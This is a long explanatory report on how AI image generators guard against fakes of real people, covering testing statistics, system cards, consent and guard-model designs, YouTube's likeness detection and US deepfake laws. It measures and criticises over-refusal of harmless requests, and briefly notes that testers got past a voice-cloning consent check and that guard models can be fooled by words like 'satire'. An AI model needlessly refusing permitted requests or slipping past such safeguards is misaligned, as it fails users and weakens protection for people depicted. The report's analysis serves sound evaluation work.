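If a tester sees no failures in 60 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so getting it down to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples larger than 30.

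The trials must be independent. If the 60 requests concern only six people and the system always treats a given person the same way, the test has only six independent trials. By the exact formula, the failure rate could then be as high as 39 percent.

#### Before and after

To measure the effect of a fix, the tester should send the same requests before and after it. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and comparing the two responses to each request removes that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this kind of analysis can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

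When each result is either a success or a failure, the usual tool is McNemar's test, which counts only the requests whose result changed after the fix. If the fix did nothing, each change is as likely to be for the worse as for the better. Five improvements and no setbacks would not meet the usual 5 percent standard, because a result that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance 6.25 percent of the time. Six improvements and no setbacks would meet it.

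Outside testers often hear about a problem only after the company has started to fix it, so they have no earlier results for comparison. They can avoid this by running a standard set of requests regularly, before any scandal. Regular testing also catches safeguards that lapse and shows how much refusals vary without an announced change, as DALL·E 3's did from week to week in 2024.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check for repeated tests, in which the tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference the method finds there is noise. The method also resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, for the same reason that a tester of likeness safeguards should resample whole people. It then uses equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a set limit. A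 company needs a test like that to show that its fix hasn't increased over-refusal, because a small sample can miss a real increase.

### Testing protection without harming anyone

A convincing fake of a county clerk taking a bribe could do real damage if it leaked, even if a tester made it to check a safeguard. The tester can recruit volunteers or invent people instead of using real people without their consent.

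Volunteers give a more realistic test. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. Local officials who volunteer would be better still, because they have real names, real websites and the right level of fame. They can supply reference photographs and judge whether the result looks like them. Their consent needn't distort the result if the tester doesn't mention it to the system.

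The people pictured should agree to each scene in advance and be able to withdraw. The tester should avoid products that post pictures publicly, as the Grok account on X does, and should delete the pictures after scoring them. The tester also has little reason to ask for sexual images, because a system can detect nudity without knowing who somebody is. Asking for a picture of the person taking a bribe or being drunk is a better test of whether prominence matters.

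The main weakness of using volunteers is that they will be few and may not be typical. An official who agrees to appear in the test may well be more used to publicity than one who declines.

Invented people are easier to find in large numbers. Datta and colleagues used 1,002 AI-generated faces for their main tests because of ethical concerns about altering real ones. But given the same instructions, the OpenAI model refused 16.6 percent of requests with one set of invented faces, 24.4 percent with another and 29.9 percent with a third. Results that vary this much between sets of invented faces may not carry over to real ones.

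The model also can't have learned an invented person's face under a name, and a web search for that person will find nothing. A company may reasonably allow pictures of people who don't exist, in which case a low refusal rate isn't a failure. The best compromise is probably to run the large test on invented people and repeat part of it with volunteers. If the results differ much, the tester should trust the ones from volunteers.

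### What OpenAI's published tests measured

In 2023, OpenAI ran something close to a prominence test on GPT-4V, a model that could answer questions about photographs. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify the people in them. It tested the model on celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who represented "semi-private and private individuals". OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98 percent of the time and could reduce its rate of correct identifications to 0 percent.

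OpenAI tested the right range of people but combined the results into a single figure. If employees had made up 2 percent of the test, the model could have answered every question about them and still refused 98 percent overall. That is unlikely, but the published figure doesn't rule it out. The accuracy figure is also weak evidence of whether private people are protected, because a model can't give a name it has never learned.

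A second part of the test dealt with this problem better. OpenAI gave the model a reference picture of a person and measured whether it could find the same person among other pictures. This works for an employee as well as for a senator, since the model needs no prior information about either. It tests recognition rather than image generation, but the same idea would suit a test of uploads.

#### ChatGPT Images 2.0

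The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mainly measures the share of forbidden pictures that the safeguards catch. OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader to determine which pictures were forbidden.

Ten judgements reduce random errors but can't correct errors caused by gaps in the grader's knowledge. As in OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3, a grader that doesn't recognise a mayor may pass a compromising picture of her, and the miss then won't show up in the detection rate.

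The card's broadest measure, the share of attempts that ended safely, can also be similar in two modes whose safeguards perform differently. It was 99.1 percent in the standard mode and 99.2 percent in "thinking" mode, because thinking mode produced few enough forbidden pictures to make up for its weaker detection. OpenAI had to run the same prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden pictures, so the 6,944 attempts in thinking mode are not all independent.

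#### ChatGPT Images 2.5

The September card is better designed for measuring change. OpenAI ran the old and new systems on the same fixed set of prompts and compared them with McNemar's test. With the main new model, the share of prompts that showed the user a forbidden picture fell from 1.64 to 1.09 percent. Neither this drop nor the change in any single policy area was statistically significant. The significant changes were in the other outcomes. For example, the share of prompts that ended in a permitted picture rose from 75.2 to 77.0 percent, and the share that were blocked fell from 23.1 to 21.9 percent.

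OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each policy area, but it can be estimated from the percentages. The figures for political prompts are consistent with a set of 282, in which the old system showed three forbidden pictures and the new one showed one. McNemar's test needs at least six improvements to give a significant result, so even a perfect new system could not have produced one there. The same method suggests that six of the nine areas started with fewer than six forbidden pictures. If these estimates are right, the lack of a significant drop reflects the size of the test more than the performance of the safeguards.

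The new system showed no forbidden pictures in the extremism category, but only 39 prompts tested that category, so the true rate could still be about 7 percent.

The figures in the "Other" row, which includes fakes of real people, are consistent with about 914 prompts, with 19 forbidden pictures from the old system and 15 from the new one. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those pictures showed real people or how well known those people were.

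The rates in the two cards also can't be compared to show a trend. In April, 27 of 3,112 standard-mode pictures, or 0.9 percent, broke the rules and got past both checks. In September, OpenAI gave a rate of 1.64 percent for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed in between. Using the same test set each time would solve this, but engineers may fix the failures it reveals until a good score mostly shows that the system can handle those prompts. A company therefore needs one fixed set for comparison and a new one for each release.

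Neither card reports how often the system refused harmless requests, so a lower failure rate could have come from better judgement or from more refusals.

### What a company would need to publish

To show that a fix covers everyone, a company would need to publish these results for the product people actually use:

- how often each of the three outcomes occurred for national figures, local officials and private people, with typed names and uploads reported separately;
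- the same results for the system before the fix, on the same requests;
- which people, wordings, acts, languages and products it held out, and who chose them;
- refusal rates for harmless requests about the same people;
- the number of people as well as the number of requests, with margins of error that allow for repeated requests about one person;
- how it checked likenesses of people its grader wouldn't recognise.

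With about 100 local officials, a tester could estimate the refusal rate for requests about them to within 10 percentage points. An outside auditor could choose the held-out cases and keep them secret from the engineers. A report on the test wouldn't have to include the volunteers' names or the prompts, which might help people get around the safeguard.

OpenAI could start without any new testing. Its "Other" category already includes prompts about real people, so it could report those separately and group them by how well known the person is. If hardly any of them concern local officials, that would be worth publishing too.

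## What designs would protect everyone, and what do they cost?

A safeguard can protect people the system has never heard of only if it works without knowing who they are or gets that information from somewhere. A company can forbid certain acts whoever the target is, require the consent of the person shown, or give a guard model written rules to apply to new cases. It can also invite people to register their faces, as YouTube does. All of these protect more people than a list of names does, but they all have drawbacks, mostly that the system refuses some harmless requests.

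### Rules about the act

To enforce a rule against sexualised edits of any real person, a system has to decide whether an uploaded photograph shows a real person and whether the edit is sexual, and neither decision requires the person's name.

OpenAI's 2025 classifier for photorealistic people comes close to making the first decision. When OpenAI tested whether it could detect a photorealistic person of any age, its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 0.905 and its recall (the share of true cases it caught) was 0.99. The test set held 2,033 pictures of photorealistic people, so the classifier missed about 20 of them. It also raised roughly 210 false alarms, on drawings and other images that weren't photorealistic.

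The classifier's caution about children also affected adults. It classified only 77.6 percent of the photorealistic adults as adults. It rarely failed to detect a person, so it must have labelled most of the rest as children, and at launch ChatGPT refused to edit pictures of children. OpenAI didn't say how many of the adults tested looked young, so the share of adults mislabelled in ordinary uploads could be much lower.

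The classifier looks for photorealistic people, whether or not they are real, so an AI-generated face can also trigger it. Refusing such an image is an over-refusal, but unlike Grok's safeguards, the system doesn't have to determine whether the person exists.

OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 bear on the second decision. The company ran hostile prompts through a version of the video model that complied with everything, then checked which of the results its filters would have stopped. According to OpenAI, the filters blocked 98.4 percent of the forbidden sexual videos that used somebody's likeness and let through 97.6 percent of the harmless ones. For sexual content without a likeness, the figures were 96.0 and 96.2 percent. On these prompts, at least, better protection for people's likenesses didn't mean blocking a larger share of harmless videos.

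A patch that bans a specific act protects everyone from the start, but only against that act. After X banned revealing edits, the Grok account still put women in leotards, and months later Grok removed a hijab on request. A company that bans one more act after each scandal is still building a list, although every new entry protects private people as well as celebrities.

Some abuse isn't visible in the picture itself. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that users might bully someone in ways that only the target would notice. A picture of a clerk with a glass of wine looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that she is a recovering alcoholic. No classifier could detect that from the picture, so she would have to see it and report it herself.

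### Consent, and how to check it

An opt-in rule protects people from the day a product launches, even if they have never heard of it. Sora 2 used this rule for its cameos, which OpenAI later renamed characters. Owners chose who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to the owner's appearance. These controls matter because somebody who agrees to appear in a friend's video hasn't agreed to everything the friend might think of.

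On March 23, 2026, OpenAI announced a looser rule for photographs, which let users upload pictures of family and friends after declaring that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to videos made from these pictures than to characters, added further limits for images of children, and watermarked any of the videos that users shared.

There was little time to see whether the new rule worked. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora to narrow its focus and free up computing power. The app and website shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for developers' access. Given the reasons for the closure, it isn't evidence against consent rules, but there is little evidence for them either. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards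 for likeness, audio, and harmful content* points out that OpenAI's March note included no external evaluation data.

An attestation by itself does little to prevent misuse, because it comes from the person with the most reason to lie and a false one takes a second to make. Honest users do learn the rule from it, and it gives the company clear grounds for banning an account, but the company has to find out about the lie first. The owner of a Sora character could see each video that used it, but a clerk whose photograph a stranger had uploaded would not have seen the video and might never have known it existed. OpenAI evidently trusted attestations less than characters, since it allowed users to do less with an attestation.

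Some voice-cloning companies ask for more than a declaration, although testers got past Descript's recorded consent statement. An image company could adapt ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA and compare an uploaded photograph with a live selfie. This would protect people whether or not they were famous, and the company could delete both pictures afterwards. But the check could confirm only that users were editing pictures of themselves. Somebody trying to animate a photograph of their late grandmother couldn't pass, and a group photograph would need a selfie from everyone in it. OpenAI's stated aim in March was to let people use pictures of family and friends, so a selfie check would have blocked most of the uses the change was meant to allow.

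### Guard models that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that is given a written policy along with the content to check, instead of being trained on labelled examples of violations. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content and returns a verdict with an explanation. In principle, a company could extend a rule from senators to all public officials by changing one sentence of the policy, without collecting examples about mayors or other officials.

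OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, handle only text, but the company already used an internal version, Safety Reasoner, to check generated images and Sora 2 videos. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 32.5 percent of the test items, compared with 46.3 percent for the larger safeguard model itself and 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could do better than a safeguard model working from the policy alone.

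#### Rules with exceptions

The case for these models rests on how they handle policies they have never met. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. They wrote three policies for each conversation, using language models, and asked each guard to name every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third restated everything in an invented framework with its own vocabulary, so that a model couldn't fall back on what it had learned about safety in training. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules:

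| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh because a typical conversation broke five to seven rules, and a guard that named all but one of them scored zero even though it would still have blocked the conversation. Newer models would probably do better. But the fall from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is a bad sign for likeness rules, which consist largely of exceptions. For example, a sensible policy might forbid realistic pictures of real people without their consent, but allow satire of officials unless it is sexual.

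Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. A user might exploit this weakness by adding the word "satire" to a request for a smear.

Judging one rule at a time recovered most of the loss from exceptions, but it takes about 29 judgements per conversation instead of one. The researchers had already matched each rule to the relevant parts of the policy, and a company would have to do that itself. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that automates some of this work. The guard finds the applicable policy in a tree of policies that the company can edit, then judges the content against it, taking 240 milliseconds on average for both steps. It chose the right branch of the tree 93.1 percent of the time and judged safety correctly 93.7 percent of the time, though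 these headline figures don't separate familiar policies from new ones.

#### The same picture under different policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, ran a comparable test on images. They paired 265 pictures with different policies, so that nearly every picture was allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical site might allow nudity that a family site bans. A guard that reacted only to the picture could do little better than the roughly 50 percent it would get by guessing.

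They also trained guards of their own on matched pairs, in which the picture stayed the same and a change of policy reversed the right answer. Part of the training penalised the model by

$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \big[\,s(\text{block} \mid \text{strict policy}) - s(\text{block} \mid \text{lenient policy})\,\big]\Big)$$

where $s$ is the model's score for answering "block" and $m$ is a chosen margin. The penalty disappears only when the strict policy produces a score at least $m$ higher than the lenient one. Since the picture is identical in both cases, the model can lower the penalty only by using the policy.

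| Judge | Correct on 16 familiar policies | Correct on 12 held-out policies | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 86.3% | 69.9% | 0.16 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard, smaller version | 86.6% | 61.1% | 0.13 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 1.0 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 0.28 s |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | |

"Familiar" and "held-out" apply only to the two PolicyShiftGuard models. People, Gemini and GPT-5.4 did better on the held-out policies, some only slightly, so those policies weren't harder in themselves. The PolicyShiftGuard models did worse on them because the policies were new to those models.

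A transfer ratio can also be calculated for these guards, using accuracy instead of refusals. Before the extra training, the model underlying the larger guard scored 54.5 percent on the familiar policies and 50.7 percent on the others. Training raised those scores by 31.8 and 19.2 points, a ratio of about 0.60. The smaller guard's ratio was only 0.26, but it did as well as the larger one on familiar policies, so a company that tested only those policies would have had no reason to pay for the larger guard.

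Guards trained under a single policy do worse when the policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same images under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that forbade pictures of a kiss. They report that existing guards followed the policy they had learned but failed badly under the others.

*LPG* (2026) used a simple check to test whether guard models apply the policy they are given. It took content that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made the content acceptable. DynaGuard, a specialised guard, changed its verdict to "safe" only 36 percent of the time. A small general-purpose model did so 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent when it could reason first. DynaGuard apparently judged much of the content without relying on the policy. If a company used such a guard and then decided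 to permit political caricature, the guard might keep blocking it.

These tests show that editing a policy can extend a safeguard to new cases, but the company has to test whether the edit did so. None of the tests measured protection against fakes of real people, famous or obscure.

#### Computing costs

Reasoning about every request takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16 percent of all the computing power in some of its launches. In some areas, it reduces this by having a small classifier decide which content a more accurate reasoning model should examine, but that model never receives anything the classifier misses.

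Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers suggest that safeguards can quickly improve to refuse fewer harmless requests and use less computing power. Anthropic writes its rules in a document, has a language model generate examples from them, and trains classifiers on the examples. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised such refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though it added 23.7 percent to the computing required, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline classifier.

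These classifiers block chatbot requests for help with things like biological weapons. Few innocent questions resemble those requests, but plenty of people have a good reason to want a picture of a mayor, so a safeguard for likenesses may not be able to keep over-refusal nearly as low.

### Registering a face

None of these checks can be enforced on a model that runs on the user's own computer, because the user can remove any filter that comes with it. A platform can still look for the resulting fake when somebody posts it.

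YouTube's likeness detection system scans newly uploaded videos for the faces of people who have joined it. To join, a person submits a government ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a template of their face. The system then shows them possible matches. They can ask YouTube to remove a video, but have no right to have it removed.

YouTube opened the system in stages and didn't start with the most famous people. It previewed the technology in 2024. By September 2025, everyone in its Partner Program had access, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). Members earn money from their videos and have met minimum subscriber and viewing requirements, according to Tech Edition's *YouTube expands AI deepfake detection tool to all creators over 18*. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports that 4 million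 creators are eligible.

In March 2026, YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* announced the next expansion, a pilot for government officials, candidates and journalists. PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* notes that the company didn't say how many people the pilot included or which countries it covered, so a town councillor couldn't tell whether she might qualify. Film stars became eligible in April, when YouTube admitted talent agencies, management firms and their clients, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026).

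On May 16, YouTube began opening its likeness detection system to all creators aged 18 or over. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* quotes a spokesman as saying that newcomers would have "the same level of protection" as people who had uploaded for a decade. YouTube does not seem to have widened access since. An adult such as a county clerk can now join if she has a channel and lives in a country where YouTube offers the feature, but minors still can't.

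Even an adult who joins gets limited protection. According to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, the system scans only new uploads and doesn't recognise cloned voices, though YouTube hoped to add that ability during 2026. It also flags genuine footage, which the person generally can't have removed on privacy grounds. And it covers only YouTube, so it would miss a fake that spreads through a town's Facebook group.

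YouTube has called the number of removal requests "very small", according to techyes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults*, which reproduces a report from The Verge. This could mean that harmful fakes of enrolled people are rare, that people tolerate most of what they find, or that the system misses many fakes.

#### The price of recognising strangers

YouTube stores the template, the selfie video and the person's full legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw. To find enrolled people, it also has to examine the faces of everyone else in a video. YouTube says it discards this data immediately and can't identify people who haven't enrolled.

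A scheme that covered every adult would therefore need a database of every adult's name and face. That database would be very useful to stalkers and to governments that wanted to identify protesters, so some of the people who most need protection would have good reason to stay out of it.

Accuracy also gets harder as the database grows. If the matcher wrongly matches a stranger to any one template with probability $f$, and the database holds $N$ templates, each stranger's face produces on average

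$$N \times f$$

false matches. Suppose $f$ is one in a million (an invented figure). With a list of 500 celebrities, about one stranger in 2,000 would match somebody. If all 4 million members of the Partner Program enrolled, every stranger would match four people on average. The company could demand a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the real fakes.

Enrolment suits platforms better than image generators because false matches are less disruptive there. An enrolled person can review a false match on YouTube in a few seconds, but a generator that blocked every match would refuse to make the user's picture.

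### How many harmless requests does protection cost?

The best public figures on over-refusal still come from OpenAI's March 2025 tests. The company's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 give none, and it has since published a card for a further version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*. The effect of adding the chat model's refusals to the filters varied with the type of content:

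| Human-written test conversations | Safe rate, filters alone | Safe rate, with refusals | Legitimate requests accepted, filters alone | Legitimate requests accepted, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Erotic content | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |

The rule about erotic content did better on both counts. With all the safeguards on, the system still let through more than twice as much violent, abusive and hateful content as erotic content, and it refused about a fifth of the legitimate requests in the first group. Nudity is fairly easy to define, but OpenAI acknowledged that bullying is hard to distinguish from self-deprecating humour, and it chose to be more permissive about such cases than it had been with DALL·E.

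Whether the extra refusals are worth having depends on how common forbidden requests are. Suppose a fraction $h$ of all requests are forbidden, and treat the figures in the top row as rates among forbidden and legitimate requests respectively. For each additional forbidden image that the refusals prevent, the number of legitimate requests they block is

$$\frac{0.085\,(1-h)}{0.016\,h}$$

If one request in ten is forbidden, the refusals block about 48 legitimate requests for each forbidden image they prevent, and if one in a hundred is, they block about 530. The real ratio was probably lower, because most people don't write like professional testers. On OpenAI's set of everyday prompts, the refusals raised the safe rate from 0.929 to 0.932 and lowered acceptance from 0.996 to 0.993. With one forbidden request in a hundred, that is about 100 legitimate requests blocked for each forbidden image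 prevented. These changes are so small that chance could account for much of them.

Refusing a hundred harmless requests for birthday cards may be justified if it prevents one fake nude, since the refused users lose a few minutes and the victim could lose far more. It seems much harder to justify if it only prevents a tasteless joke about a president. A single overall threshold treats both cases the same way, so there is good reason to set the strictness of each rule separately.

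OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture where it could, rather than refuse. On the same hostile prompts, 6.7 percent of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0 percent in the standard mode. This is kinder to a user who wanted something close to what the rules allow. But it can also hide over-refusal, because a cartoonist who asks for a biting picture and gets a bland one won't be counted as a refused request.

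### Satire, news and officials' public conduct

The strongest objection to protecting everyone is that some people shouldn't be able to stop others from depicting them. A consent rule would let a mayor veto a cartoon about her own budget. The objection matters for minor officials as much as for presidents. A councillor who votes to close a library has used public power, and a town with no newspaper may depend on amateurs to mock him for it.

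These protections can also hinder news reporting. A reporter might want to illustrate a documented meeting that nobody photographed, or reproduce a fake to show readers how easily it was made. A generator can't easily distinguish that reporter from someone who plans to post the picture as real.

YouTube keeps parody and satire "even when used to critique world leaders", and it weighs whether a video is realistic and carries an AI label. It can also examine the title, the caption and the rest of the channel, which gives it an advantage over a generator that has to decide before any of these exist.

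Someone still has to decide what written policy a guard model should follow. In Piao and colleagues' test of five policies on the same set of images, the loosest forbade none of them and the strictest forbade 59 percent. A guard that applied all five perfectly would enforce a ban on kissing as reliably as a ban on fake nudes.

The reply to the satirists is that a rule can treat an official's public conduct differently from anybody's body. One possible version looks like this:

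| Request | President | Town councillor | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised edit | block | block | block |
| Realistic fake of a crime or an affair | block | block | block |
| Obvious cartoon about a decision in office | allow | allow | does not arise |
| Obvious cartoon meant to humiliate | allow | allow if it concerns public conduct | block |

The designs in the first two rows don't depend on how famous a person is, so a system can apply them to people it doesn't recognise. But they rule out some real satire, because a joke can be a realistic photograph. OpenAI's 2026 election rule offers a compromise by substituting cartoon-like illustrations.

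Only the cartoons require the system to know that somebody holds public office. If it fails to recognise a councillor, it will treat her as a private person and may refuse a cartoon that it should allow. That is a loss for local satire, but the user can often fix it by naming her office and the vote the cartoon is about. Somebody could falsely claim that a neighbour holds office to get a cruel cartoon of them, but the lie wouldn't get a fake nude or a realistic picture of the neighbour taking a bribe.

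## Whom do the laws on impersonation protect?

Protecting everyone costs a company money and annoys some of its users, so it may not do it unless the law makes leaving people unprotected more expensive. Whether a law does that depends on whom it protects and who has to comply with it, which could be the maker of the AI system, the user who makes or posts a fake, or the platform that hosts it.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Which fakes | Whom or what it restricts |
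|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election law (2019) | candidates, and the election itself | deceptive videos in the 30 days before an election | people who make and publish them |
| Arizona label law (2024) | politicians | unlabelled fakes in the 90 days before an election | people who make them |
| California's AB 2655 (2024) | candidates, elected officials, elections officials | deceptive election content in set periods | large platforms |
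| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | anyone | intimate images | people who publish them, and platforms |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | anyone | unlicensed copies of a voice or likeness | distributors, platforms, and tools built mainly for this |
| Danish bill (October 2026) | anyone | realistic imitations shared without consent | people who share them, and platforms |
| EU ban (Parliament vote, June 2026) | anyone | sexualised fakes | AI tools that make them |

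### Election laws

By January 9, 2026, 28 US states had laws on deepfakes in political communications and 46 had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. By June, more than 30 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Federal law did not regulate political ads that used deepfakes.

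The most common kind of state law only requires fakes to be labelled. Other states ban deceptive imitations or let people sue over any unauthorised use of their likeness. In most states, a candidate shown in a fake can sue whoever paid for the ad. In a few, such as Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Victims there don't need a lawyer, but they can do nothing if the state declines to act.

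More than half of the laws that Ballotpedia counted applied only within a set number of days before an election. Texas has one of the strictest, with up to a year in jail for making and publishing a deepfake video to deceive people and hurt a candidate or influence the result. But it covers only the 30 days before an election. In 2026, months before the November election, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an 85-second ad in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat, read out the real Talarico's old tweets. The fake Talarico also praised the tweets, in words the committee seems to have made up ("oh, this one is so touching").

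The ad ran too early for the Texas law to apply. Even if it had run in October, prosecutors would have had to prove intent to deceive, and the ad was labeled "AI GENERATED." The label was so faint that Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, missed it the first time he watched the ad, according to Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*.

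The Texas law also covers attempts to influence the election result, so it might apply to a fake showing a county clerk destroying ballots. It would not apply in the days after the vote, when such a fake might be most useful to the losing side.

Arizona's laws give even a governor little protection. In October 2025, somebody posted a six-second deepfake of Governor Katie Hobbs promising that voters wouldn't recognise their state by the end of her next term. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that it broke neither of the state's two deepfake laws. One requires a label on deepfakes posted within 90 days of an election, and Hobbs's next election was more than a year away. Once a politician has gone to court, the fine is $10 a day, or $900 for the full 90 days. The other law lets candidates ask a judge to declare that a picture or video is fake, but the judge can't order its removal or punish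 anyone.

Both laws seem to offer almost no protection to an official who isn't running for office. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer at Arizona's Secretary of State's Office, warned that a fake could show an election official or "the principal of your kid's school," neither of whom is a candidate.

California went furthest towards covering minor officials. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and allowed candidates, elected officials and elections officials to take platforms to court if they failed to comply. A companion law, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive election material with malice. It applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days after, when fakes about vote counting are likely to appear.

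Federal judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and barred California from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble. That ruling concerned platforms that host other people's content, so it doesn't settle whether a company is liable for what its own generator produces. He also blocked AB 2839 entirely, holding that it violated the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025. A court has also overturned a Hawaii law, according to Wiley Rein.

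### Intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, protects private individuals as well as candidates and celebrities. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is "authentic or synthetic," according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

Platforms got a further year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove a reported image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement*. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation and says the duty applies broadly to websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content.

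The FTC (2026) has opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. Ordinary people, such as a county clerk, can file a complaint there without paying a lawyer. The agency also sent reminders to many companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

An FTC warning letter drafted for "nudify" services, which make people in photographs appear nude, shows how the Act applies to AI tools. The FTC treats such a service as a platform and objects, among other things, that it gives people no way to request the removal of intimate images on it. The letter says it isn't a formal finding that the recipient broke the law.

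The platform rules concern images already online. A service that makes a fake nude and shows it only to the user who requested it may have nothing to take down. If the user posts the picture elsewhere and the victim has it removed, the user can generate a slightly different one. Because the new picture is not an identical copy, the victim has to request removal again.

The Act also covers only intimate images. It protects the mayor of College Park from a fake nude as fully as it protects a film star, but pictures of the mayor kissing a stranger in a bar, or of a woman without her hijab, are not intimate images in the usual legal sense.

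### The right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it comes from state law, so its scope varies. Many states let anybody sue, famous or not, but the damages usually depend on the market value of the person's likeness.

Suppose an advertiser, without permission, uses the faces of an actor who charges $500,000 for an endorsement and a county clerk who has never been asked for one. The actor has lost a fee that would easily pay for a lawsuit. The clerk may be just as upset, but has lost almost nothing that a court can put a price on. The traditional right of publicity is also poorly suited to smears, because someone who posts a fake of the clerk taking a bribe usually isn't selling anything.

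Newer laws are less tied to commerce, though the entertainment industry has influenced them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives individuals a right to their voice and likeness, and it also protects record labels that have contracts with artists. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, contains a similar provision, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

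The NO FAKES Act would effectively create the first federal right of publicity, as Music Business Worldwide's *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership* points out. Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor whose complaint led Google to withdraw Gemma from AI Studio, has said the bill should protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

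The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. It was waiting for a vote by the full Senate in July, according to Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to include it in a larger package that would override some state AI laws.

Under the bill, platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised deepfakes could have to pay up to $750,000 for each one. Makers of AI systems would face much less pressure, because the bill would ban only products and services "primarily designed" to create such fakes. That would cover a nudify app, but probably not ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, which people use for many other things.

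The committee's version limits liability when a deepfake resembles a non-famous person by coincidence, but not when it resembles a famous one. This is reasonable, since any invented face will look like somebody. But a user who deliberately copied a clerk's face could also claim coincidence, which would be much harder to believe if the face were Taylor Swift's.

### Denmark and the European Union

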